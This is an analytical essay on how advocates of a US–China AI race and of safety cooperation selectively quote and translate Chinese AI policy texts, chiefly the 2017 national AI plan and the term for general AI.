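# Selective Translation of Chinese AI Policy by Advocates of an AI Race and of US–China Safety Cooperation

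## The two readings and the Chinese words in dispute

Western arguments over how to deal with China on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on Chinese plans, speeches and company statements that most people on either side know only in English. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, cited it as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. In 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies the language of Chinese politics and media, cited the same pledge as a perfect example of Western observers imagining a convergence.

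The race reading holds that Chinese texts show a drive for AI dominance, military advantage or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks), and that the United States must outpace it. Much of this argument goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, recalled that many prominent people called the plan a "Sputnik moment". He thinks they mistook a statement of priorities for proof of a lead. Two policies usually go with the race reading. One is a crash programme to reach AGI first, which the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended in November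 2024 on the model of the Manhattan Project. The other, which has much wider support, is export control to keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

Some analysts accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI but reject the claim that China is racing to build AGI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, and talk less about AGI than American companies do. The article names exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. It ends with advice on how the United States should compete, such as by funding open-source models.

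In the cooperation reading, Chinese texts show concern about AI risks that the United States shares and could act on jointly with China. Besides Singer, Colville lists as proponents Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Sheehan argues that the ambiguous term "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international worries about existential risk. Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." This reading supports dialogue between the governments and, in time, agreements on testing, on warning each other of accidents and on limits to what AI may do.

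Both labels describe arguments rather than people. Colville rejects Singer's conclusion about the pledge but says in the same article that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks. Someone who thought every Chinese statement on safety was insincere could also support safety talks for other reasons. Former American officials have argued that talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Vincent Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

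### Where the official talks stand

Washington is pursuing both policies at once. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open talks on AI, and the two sides held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed on a standing dialogue, with another round in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.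 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump spoke against global rules for AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later listed an agreement on AI in war among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*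 (2026). The agreement's scope is uncertain, because Bessent said in the same sentence that humans are to take part in "any military decisions" and that the ban on autonomy covers "major military actions". In the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. How far American negotiators should trust a Chinese promise on AI is therefore a practical question, and people use quotations from Chinese texts as part of the evidence.

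### How a Chinese text reaches an English reader

Few of the people who weigh that evidence start from the Chinese text, and even that text may be incomplete. According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, until 2026 Xi's fullest remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. Her comments appeared in *Forum*, a round-up of specialists' views from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy.

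Next comes the official English version, which a Chinese ministry, state news agency or company writes for foreign readers. Think tanks and academics make their own translations of texts they judge worth the effort, often in full and with notes. Machine translation covers everything else within seconds, but where a Chinese word has two English equivalents, it normally gives one with no sign that there was another. An analyst writing a report then takes a sentence or phrase from one of these versions, and a journalist may take the phrase from the report. The journalist's reader sees perhaps a dozen words and often can't tell whether a ministry, a scholar or software translated them.

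The American and Chinese governments' English texts of the September agreement on AI talks could lead readers to different conclusions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times story reposted by ChinaTechNews, is unusual in quoting the two side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council's English text has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise almost identical. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, but specialists have long used the word for systems far beyond human ability. The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese state news agency's English dispatch, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. An analyst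 with only the American text could report that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence, and could use that as proof of Chinese ambition or of Chinese alarm. The Chinese government's English wording supports neither reading, and the potentially misleading term was Washington's own choice rather than a translation from Chinese.

### What counts as selective translation

Selective translation means presenting a foreign text through chosen passages, renderings or cuts that favour one conclusion, even if every quoted word is accurate. It differs from mistranslation, which any competent bilingual can correct from the sentence alone. For example, translating the Chinese word for "controllable" as "controlled" turns a possibility into a fact. To show that a quotation is selective, a critic has to check the rest of the paragraph, the rest of the document or other documents of the same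 kind. The definition does not depend on motive, so it can cover a writer who quotes a passage because it was the only one available in English.

Selection can enter at five points between a Chinese text and an English argument:

1. Passage: a long document has many sentences, and a writer picks a few. Both readings, for example, draw on the 2017 plan.
2. Term: where a Chinese word has more than one accurate English equivalent, the translator settles on one.
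3. Cut: a quotation starts and stops somewhere, and a warning about risk can lose the clause on growth that balanced it, or the reverse.
4. Speaker: a president, a ministry, a company and a professor may all appear in English as "China". The signatories of the December 2024 pledge were companies.
5. Inference: a writer moves from the words to an intention. Singer went from the companies' signatures to a consensus on safeguards; Colville went from technical standards that some of those companies helped to draft to what the pledge's language meant to them.

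Translation studies describes part of this. Mona Baker, professor emerita at the University of Manchester, argued in *Translation and Conflict* (2006) that translators take part in a conflict by retelling the stories through which it is fought. Her chapter on framing lists several devices. "Selective appropriation of textual material" is the omission or addition of parts of a text to mute or stress some side of its story. "Framing by labelling" is the choice of a name for a person, event or thing, and the two names for the September dialogue are a clear example. The linguist Andrew Chesterman, interviewing Baker in *Ethics of Renarration* (2008), concluded that one must consider which texts people translate as well as how they translate them. Baker does not treat accuracy as sufficient either. Her later article on the reading list for the University of Manchester's *Narrative analysis* is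 subtitled "'Accurate' Translations, Suspicious Frames".

Baker's categories partly fit the five points. The choice of passage and the cut are forms of selective appropriation, and the choice of term is a form of labelling. Inference resembles what Baker calls causal emplotment, which is arranging events into a story so that one explains another. The choice of speaker has no close match. A larger difficulty is that Baker treats every translation as a retelling from a particular standpoint, so finding selection in a text does not show that the text misleads. To judge between stories, Baker uses two tests from the communication scholar Walter Fisher, coherence (whether a story is consistent) and fidelity (whether it fits the hearer's experience and values). The race reading and the cooperation reading can each pass both tests with their own audiences. Deciding between them requires a comparison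 with Chinese texts that the quotation left out, which is a question of evidence more than of translation theory.

### Anquan, kekong, shikong and stock phrases

Three Chinese words cause much of the dispute over terms. One is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety", as in *shipin anquan* (食品安全, food safety), and "security", as in *guojia anquan* (国家安全, national security). An English translator of *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) must choose between "AI safety", which to many specialists suggests accidents and systems that go wrong by themselves, and "AI security", which suggests hackers, spies and the state. Neither translation is wrong. The official English version of the 2024 pledge avoided the choice by using both, as "AI safety and security". What Chinese regulators include in *anquan* in practice is disputed, and Colville holds that the political security of the regime comes first.

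*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", without specifying who does the controlling or what the danger is. Arcesati calls controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy whose meaning varies widely, from political control to cybersecurity to a preference for domestic technology. The preference for domestic technology is clear in the common official phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", which officials apply to chips and software that no foreign supplier can cut off. A translator who writes "under human control" for *kekong* alone has added a controller from the context, perhaps rightly.

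*Shikong* (失控) means "loss of control", and in everyday Chinese it describes a car that skids off the road. It is the more specific word, since nobody would use it for dependence on a foreign chip-maker. When Xi used it about AI in July 2026, Arcesati thought he was most probably referring to AI systems misbehaving, and identified this as his first known mention of that danger for AI in particular. Arcesati added that it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intend) as foreign safety researchers understand it. This caution is reasonable because *shikong* describes an outcome without specifying the cause, which could be a flaw in the system's training, an intruder or a careless operator.

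A stock phrase, or *tifa* (提法), is a fixed official wording repeated across Chinese documents. On 24 September 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the recent negotiations, during which the first AI dialogue took place, had followed "the principles of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation". A hopeful writer could quote the line as a sign of goodwill on AI, but in the Global Times report it introduces a passage on tariffs and trade councils, and Chinese diplomats use similar words on almost any subject. Stock phrases can also seem to support the race reading. *Qiangguo* (强国), literally "strong country", sounds like a bid for supremacy in an AI document, but China also has official plans to become a *qiangguo* in education and in sport.

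Because the presence of a stock phrase reveals so little, experienced readers of Chinese documents look for changes in wording or placement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observed that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, or in a dutiful catch-all mention beside other topics, and that Xi gave it a prominent place in July 2026. Lu called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. Seeing the shift requires knowledge of the earlier speeches, so a reader who has only one quotation from one speech cannot check it.

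## Which passages are quoted: the 2017 national AI plan

The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. By 1 August, four specialists in Chinese technology policy, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, had translated all of it. Since then, readers who don't know Chinese have been able to look up any line quoted from the plan in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) and read the paragraph around it.

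The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) starts with China's position in AI and the principles behind its policy, then sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. A long list of tasks follows, from basic theory to farm machinery. Shorter chapters then cover funding, law, ethics and training, and which bodies will carry out the plan. By a rough count of lines in the Chinese original, about 31% of the text is on research, 14% on industry, and 10% on uses in society, such as teaching, medicine, courts and policing. The section on military–civilian integration makes up about 1%. The paragraphs on risk and regulation make up 4%, or 6% with remarks scattered through other chapters. Most of the rest covers infrastructure, money, administration and the goals.

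Each set of goals combines a standing in the world, a size for the industry and a stage in making rules:

| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
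| 2030 | World-leading level overall; main or major world centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Fuller laws and ethical norms |

The race reading quotes from the second column and the cooperation reading from the last.

### The lines behind the race reading

The plan has many passages that a writer could quote to show Chinese ambition. In the opening paragraph, the State Council says it aims to seize a "major strategic opportunity" and build China's "first-mover advantage". The line about seizing the "strategic initiative" in international competition follows soon afterwards. The 2030 goals include occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology and making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". One research goal is human–machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but the phrase *tongyong rengong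 zhineng*, which can mean AGI, occurs only once, in a list of research topics.

The word for national defence, *guofang* (国防), appears eleven times in the plan. The most important use is where the State Council makes the integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence the plan's main line. In the short military section, the State Council calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming (DigiChina translates this literally as "military deduction") and equipment. It also calls for civilian researchers to join major defence projects and for defence laboratories to pass their results to civilian industry.

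The "strategic initiative" line is more defensive in context than it looks alone. Just before it, the State Council describes the world's major developed countries as treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and as trying to gain *zhudaoquan* (主导权), the power to lead or dominate. It then describes China's situation as increasingly complex and concludes that China must grasp the *zhanlüe zhudong* (战略主动), the strategic initiative. *Zhudaoquan*, the plan's nearest term to "dominance", occurs only once and refers to what China's competitors are seeking. DigiChina's translation uses "initiative" for both terms, so a reader without Chinese can't see the difference. The wording is weak evidence of restraint, however, since governments often present their ambitions as a response to someone else's.

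Chinese planners had a foreign example in mind. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Two professors who advised on the plan called the victory a "Sputnik moment", according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018). Americans later used the same phrase about the plan.

### From "innovation center" to "dominate"

The Chinese for the 2030 goal is *shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin* (世界主要人工智能创新中心). *Zhuyao* (主要) means "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase leaves open whether China is to be the main centre or one of several. DigiChina's translators chose "the world's primary". Elsewhere in the document they translated *zhuyao* as "major" ("the world's major developed countries") and "main" ("the main driving force"). In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary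 the translators published alongside the translation, Kania preferred "premier innovation center".

China's official English versions were weaker. The State Council's summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the goal as "a global innovation center". Zhang's report in the state-run China Daily, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), gives it as "an innovation center of artificial intelligence". Both omit *zhuyao*, so foreigners who relied on them read a more modest goal than Chinese officials did.

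Accounts outside China stated the goal more strongly than the plan did. An entry in Global Trade Alert (2017), a database of trade measures, dated the day of the plan's release, gives the aim as "unquestioned world leader". In November Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, told a Washington conference that he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple". In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt (2017) said that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He added, "the [Chinese] government said that."

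The first part of Schmidt's statement was close to what the government had said. The plan's goal for 2020 was to be in step with the world's advanced level, which is a reasonable definition of catching up. For 2025, it expected only some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level, which more than one country can do at once. Schmidt added the words "us" and "dominate", and the plan never names the United States.

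Schmidt's own forecast was milder than his summary of China's goal. When an audience member asked where the two countries would stand in five years, he said they would "possibly" be at about the same level, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) nevertheless opened by reporting that Schmidt had told the audience it "won't be long" before China overtakes the United States, which presented his summary of a Chinese goal as his own prediction.

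The 2030 date was still in use more than seven years later. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI policy, including relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The first paragraph of OpenAI (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and two pages later the party was "determined to become the global leader by 2030". The letter has footnotes for other claims, but none for either statement about China. The date suggests that they derive from the 2017 plan, perhaps through several intermediate sources. In October OpenAI (2025) wrote in another submission that China had a "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030". By then the State Council had issued a newer national document, the "AI+" plan of August 2025, as ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* reported.

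Some of these paraphrases are more accurate than others. "Global leader" is close to the plan, particularly given its lines on commanding heights and world-leading levels. OpenAI attributes the plan to the Party instead of the State Council, but this is a small change because the State Council wrote that it was following the Party leadership's requirements. "Overtake us" is a defensible inference, since China admitted in the plan that it was behind, and a country that is behind can become the world's main centre only by passing the one in front. But this inference depends on how *zhuyao* is translated, and it fails if the word means "a major". "Dominate" doesn't follow under either translation, because a main centre of innovation can have strong rivals.

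### The lines behind the cooperation reading

The plan's most quotable sentence on risk ends with a call for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The chapter on supporting measures adds a code of conduct for people who design AI products, a system for tracing responsibility, and supervision of AI from algorithm design to use. The passage that matters most for diplomacy is in the same chapter. In it, the State Council pledges to "actively participate in global governance of AI", deepen cooperation on laws and international rules, and face global challenges jointly.

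The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a compilation of Chinese statements updated in October 2026, opens with the claim that Beijing has "consistently" shown a "willingness to engage" with other countries on governing AI since at least 2017. The only support for that date is a footnote citing the DigiChina translation of the plan as a whole, and the memo quotes no passage from it. The plan's undertaking on global governance is enough to support "willingness", but "consistently" needs more evidence, and the next oldest item in the memo dates from 2023.

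The plan gives much less support to the idea that China was worried about the same dangers as Western safety researchers. The paragraph that ends with "safe, reliable, and controllable" lists changes in employment, disruption to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations, followed by effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. A later section tells regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Neither passage mentions AI escaping human control, and the word *shikong* ("loss of control") does not occur anywhere in the plan. The meaning of "controllable" is a separate dispute, but the risks listed make it hard to read the word here as a reference to that danger.

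A possible exception is the phrase *jiqiren yihua* (机器人异化), which DigiChina translates as "robot alienation". It appears among the "major international common problems" that China wants to study with other countries. *Yihua* is the usual Chinese word for alienation in Marxist philosophy, where people's own creations come to dominate them as a hostile power. The phrase could refer to robots turning against their makers, or to people becoming estranged from their work or from each other because of robots. The State Council did not explain it. The phrase is the best evidence in the plan of early official concern about loss of control, but its meaning is too unclear to prove much.

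Advocates of cooperation also leave out part of the meaning when they shorten the sentence on risk, which begins "While vigorously developing AI". That opening makes caution a condition of growth rather than an alternative to it. The chapter's section on law has a similar purpose. Its heading refers to rules that "promote the development of AI", and in it the State Council calls for safety regulations for self-driving cars and service robots soon so that companies can put the technology to use quickly. In the paragraph before the one on risk, the State Council looks forward to AI that can detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and calls AI's role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". The plan therefore presents social stability both as something AI might damage and as something the state could use AI to enforce. An American official who endorsed "shared concern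 about AI and social stability" would be agreeing to more than protection against accidents.

The plan's international engagement also extends beyond safety talks. The State Council wants Chinese companies to buy foreign AI firms, recruit leading scientists from abroad and take their technical standards overseas. An earlier commitment to take part in global "research and development and management of AI" comes straight after a sentence on sharing technology between the armed forces and civilians. Someone who quoted only one of those sentences could make the plan appear to be about either military-civil fusion or global governance.

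Three errors in DigiChina's translation make the plan look slightly more ambitious or less worried than it is, so the case for cooperation is slightly harder to make from the English than from the Chinese. In the guiding principles, the translators left out a phrase about responding to risks and challenges with foresight (前瞻应对风险挑战). In the paragraph on risk, they wrote "legal and social theories" where the Chinese has law and social ethics, apparently confusing *lunli* (伦理, ethics) with *lilun* (理论, theory). They also dropped the word "overall" (总体) from the 2030 goal of reaching world-leading levels. These are ordinary mistranslations in a long and difficult text, and the translators invited corrections. Deliberate selection is unlikely, since Triolo and Webster praised the plan's attention to regulation in the commentary published the same day.

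### Weakness and money

The State Council's account of China's weaknesses does little to support either reading. The Council acknowledged "a gap" with developed countries in original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, software and materials. It also said that top researchers were "far from meeting demand". In the same pages it boasted, among other things, that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents and led the world in speech and image recognition, but its overall verdict was that China was behind.

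The plan's admission that China was behind is awkward for anyone who cites the plan as proof that the United States has lost its lead, the mistake Ding complained of in 2023. It does not weaken the claim that China wants to lead. Triolo and Webster thought the admission made that ambition clearer, because the drafters set their goals knowing how hard they would be to reach. The gap also complicates reading the plan as support for cooperation, because a government trying to catch up might welcome international rules that slow the leader or resist any that would keep it in second place. The plan does not show which of these applies to China.

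Schmidt's summary, OpenAI's sentences about 2030 and MIRI's memo all omit the industry targets, the most concrete part of the goals. The 2030 target for the core industry was about $150 billion a year at the exchange rate of the time. Ding calculated that the 2020 target alone required the industry to grow tenfold in three years. Ding also warned that the line between core and related industries is fuzzy, which makes the larger figures easier to reach on paper. A reader who saw the targets next to the phrase "innovation center" would probably think of an industrial policy, with factories, hospitals and start-ups as its main customers, before an arms race.

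### How much weight the plan can bear

The four translators disagreed about the plan, though all of them had read the full text. Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a Christmas list that gave little idea of how to get the presents except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he warned against dismissing the plan, because drafting such a document uses up "real political capital" and considerable resources would follow. He thought it just as wrong to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Modernising the armed forces was one of several goals, which also included addressing the cost of health care in an ageing country and traffic in its big cities.

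Triolo and Webster saw much of the plan as an attempt by a declining Ministry of Science and Technology to stay relevant by linking AI to nearly every programme it ran, while private companies did the important work. They found the plan's recognition of the need for law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", but noted that Chinese rules would reflect the Chinese system of government. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole. A speech system trained on Chinese data, for instance, might be the best in the world but have no market in other languages.

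Kania came closest to the race reading. She emphasised the detail of the research agenda, the money behind it and the plan to use civilian advances in future warfare, and concluded that China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". Her contribution shows that a reader can reach that conclusion from the full text without exaggerating any of it. She also reported the shortcomings that the State Council admitted, and expected the transfer of technology between civilian and military uses to be difficult.

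DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later looked back at the three views without choosing between them. It credited Chinese officials, companies and researchers with "remarkable efforts" since 2017, but suggested that the plan's drafters might admit their 2030 targets were "educated guesses".

Ding's report of March 2018 treated the plan as one in a series of AI initiatives and "not the be-all and end-all" of Chinese AI strategy. The central government had already made AI one of its large state research projects in February 2017, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all using the plan to pursue their own interests. Ding judged economic benefit to be the "primary, immediate driving force". On an index he built from measures of chips, data, research and commercial activity, China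 scored 17 and the United States 33, though he called the method a first attempt and the exact numbers unimportant.

### Whether quoting the ambition is fair

People who quote the 2030 goal can fairly reply that ambition is the plan's main theme. Research and industry fill almost half the text, and risk and regulation about a twentieth. Ding, who spent much of his report correcting exaggerations, wrote that the plan "clearly outlines China's ambition to lead the world in AI". In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, called it a major step towards making China "a global leader in science and technology". CNAS (2019), the think tank that had hosted Schmidt, found that China's leaders, including Xi, believed the country should pursue global leadership in AI and depend less on imported technology. Triolo and Goodrich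 (2018) noted that the press had made more of the 2030 goal than of "less flashy goals" such as regulation, but a newspaper that could quote only one sentence from the plan would have been right to choose the one stating that goal.

The claim that China's main aim is to lead is about the whole plan, so it depends on how much of the text supports it. A single passage is enough to show that China has offered to take part in global governance, and the State Council did make that offer. Advocates of cooperation go beyond the text only when they cite the offer, or the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", to suggest that safety was a leading concern in 2017 or that it meant keeping AI from escaping control.

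The length of the military section is also an imperfect guide to how much defence mattered. The section is tiny, but a government is unlikely to publish its most important military projects in a civilian plan, and the integration of AI with defence is part of the plan's main line. Creemers's point that some phrases were included for the sake of bureaucratic peace doesn't settle the question, because he didn't say which phrases he meant, and they could be the military ones or the ethical ones. The plan is good evidence that China wanted military benefits from AI, but not of how highly it ranked them.

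It is therefore fair to quote the ambition in the State Council's words, including "primary" if the writer mentions that "major" is also a possible translation. That defence does not cover "dominate", which was Schmidt's own word. He told his audience that the Chinese government had said it, so they could not have known it was his.

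## How a term is translated for the race reading: AGI or general-purpose AI

The race reading usually requires that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does. That is a more specific aim than leading the world in AI, which a government may want mainly for its factories and hospitals. Much of the textual evidence for the AGI aim is a single term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Its last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* (通用) means "general", "common" or "for general use", as in *tongyong jisuanji* (通用计算机), a general-purpose computer. The term can therefore mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or software that does many jobs instead of one, as ChatGPT did when it came out in 2022.

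### One phrase and three translations

The term appears once in the 2017 plan, in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The last topic under the first area, "big data intelligence", is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, literally "data-driven *tongyong rengong zhineng* mathematical models and theories". The DigiChina translators mistook "mathematical" for "data" and wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The phrase "artificial general intelligence" doesn't appear in their translation, and few readers would connect "common AI" with AGI.

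The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses a more literal version, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025). The paper treats the phrase as proof that the Party's idea of "frontier" AI has always included AGI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further. In the summary of a study of Chinese scientific papers, it says that China announced in the plan its intent to create "broadly capable artificial intelligence", also called AGI.

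Chinese grammar allows a weaker reading than either of these, in which *tongyong* describes the models, not the AI, and the topic is general-purpose mathematical models for AI. Three items later in the same box, the State Council lists *tongyong* computing paradigms and models for swarm intelligence (many people or machines solving a problem together). The word cannot refer to AGI there, and DigiChina's translators again wrote "common". The State Council set no target or date for either topic. The plan's line about human–machine systems that "approach or exceed" human intelligence is better evidence of high ambition, although it concerns people and machines working together.

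When China "began pursuing AGI" depends on the translation. If CSET is right, China began on its own initiative in July 2017, a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model. If the phrase meant general-purpose models, the first statement by national leaders came in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT, and looks like a reaction to an American product. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI was already warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and saying that the company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article by Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer.

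The Jamestown article gives inconsistent dates. It quotes the term from the 2017 plan, then says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name. More seriously, it reads AGI into Chinese texts that use other words. In June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting on "general large models" (*tongyong da moxing*, 通用大模型), the ordinary Chinese name for systems like ChatGPT, and the article concludes that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 does not directly mention AGI, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), yet the article says the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The texts support the claim that Beijing wanted large models used throughout the economy, which is a different policy from pursuing AGI.

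Analysts can also read ideas from the AGI debate into an ordinary phrase. In the CSET report *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) inferred from the 2017 plan's "first-mover advantage" (*xianfa youshi*, 先发优势) that the gap between China and everyone else would keep widening, because AI might learn to produce better versions of itself. *Xianfa youshi* is a standard business term, and the State Council did not connect it with self-improving machines.

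### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

In late April 2023 the official summary of a Politburo meeting included the line 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险, meaning that officials should take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, build an environment for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. Fynn Heide, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, noted that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted the technology.

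English versions of the line differ. *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, said the Politburo wanted attention given to "the development of artificial general intelligence", with no note on other translations. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, wrote "general artificial intelligence" and explained in a footnote that translators also use "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context.

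The Politburo did not define the term, but Party newspapers soon did. The Economic Daily described an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A People's Daily article contrasted *tongyong* AI with *zhuanyong* (专用), or specialised, AI, which can only do particular tasks. This article became the sceptics' main evidence. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing towards AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argued that articles in the Party press clarify what the leadership means, and that this one described systems that can do several tasks and did not mention AI that could outthink people.

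That summary leaves out a part of the article that counts against it. Chan, who is also a sceptic, printed the passage in both languages. In it, *tongyong* AI is "also known as strong AI" (*qiang rengong zhineng*, 强人工智能), a term that English-speaking researchers commonly use for human-level AI. The passage also describes *tongyong* AI as able to "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way" and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Chan still concluded that the term was closer to "general-purpose AI", and part of the passage supports this, because its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which is far from superintelligence. The Skeptic also reported the newspaper's view that the technology was in its "early stages", which suggests that some form of it already existed. The People's Daily seems to have used one term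 for everything from ChatGPT to a machine that reasons like a person, so translating it only as "AGI" or only as "general-purpose AI" loses part of that range.

Officials acting on the Politburo's sentence mostly treated it as an instruction to support large models. The industry ministry made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects the ministry described were meant to produce data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The city of Beijing published measures on computing power, training data and algorithms. Chan found that the terms for AI and AGI seemed "almost interchangeable" in such local documents.

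The Beijing measures also have features that a plain industrial policy would not need. The Jamestown article reports that officials wanted to explore "new paths" (新路径) to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and systems modelled on the brain. They also wanted more work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), getting an AI system to do what people intend. Heide noted that this research was central to safety work at some leading developers of large models. So at least some of the drafters had been reading the same research as the companies that wanted to build AGI.

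### The case for "AGI"

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who led the 2022 CSET report, make the best linguistic argument for the race reading's translation. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, they said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably". Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term, as in the abstract of *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by Miao, Wang and colleagues in a Chinese automation journal.

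In Kuo's interview, Hannas and Chang said that the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". By this account, the Chinese term meant AGI from the start, and "general-purpose AI" is a later and looser use. Hannas and Chang concluded that the United States and China were "talking the same endgame".

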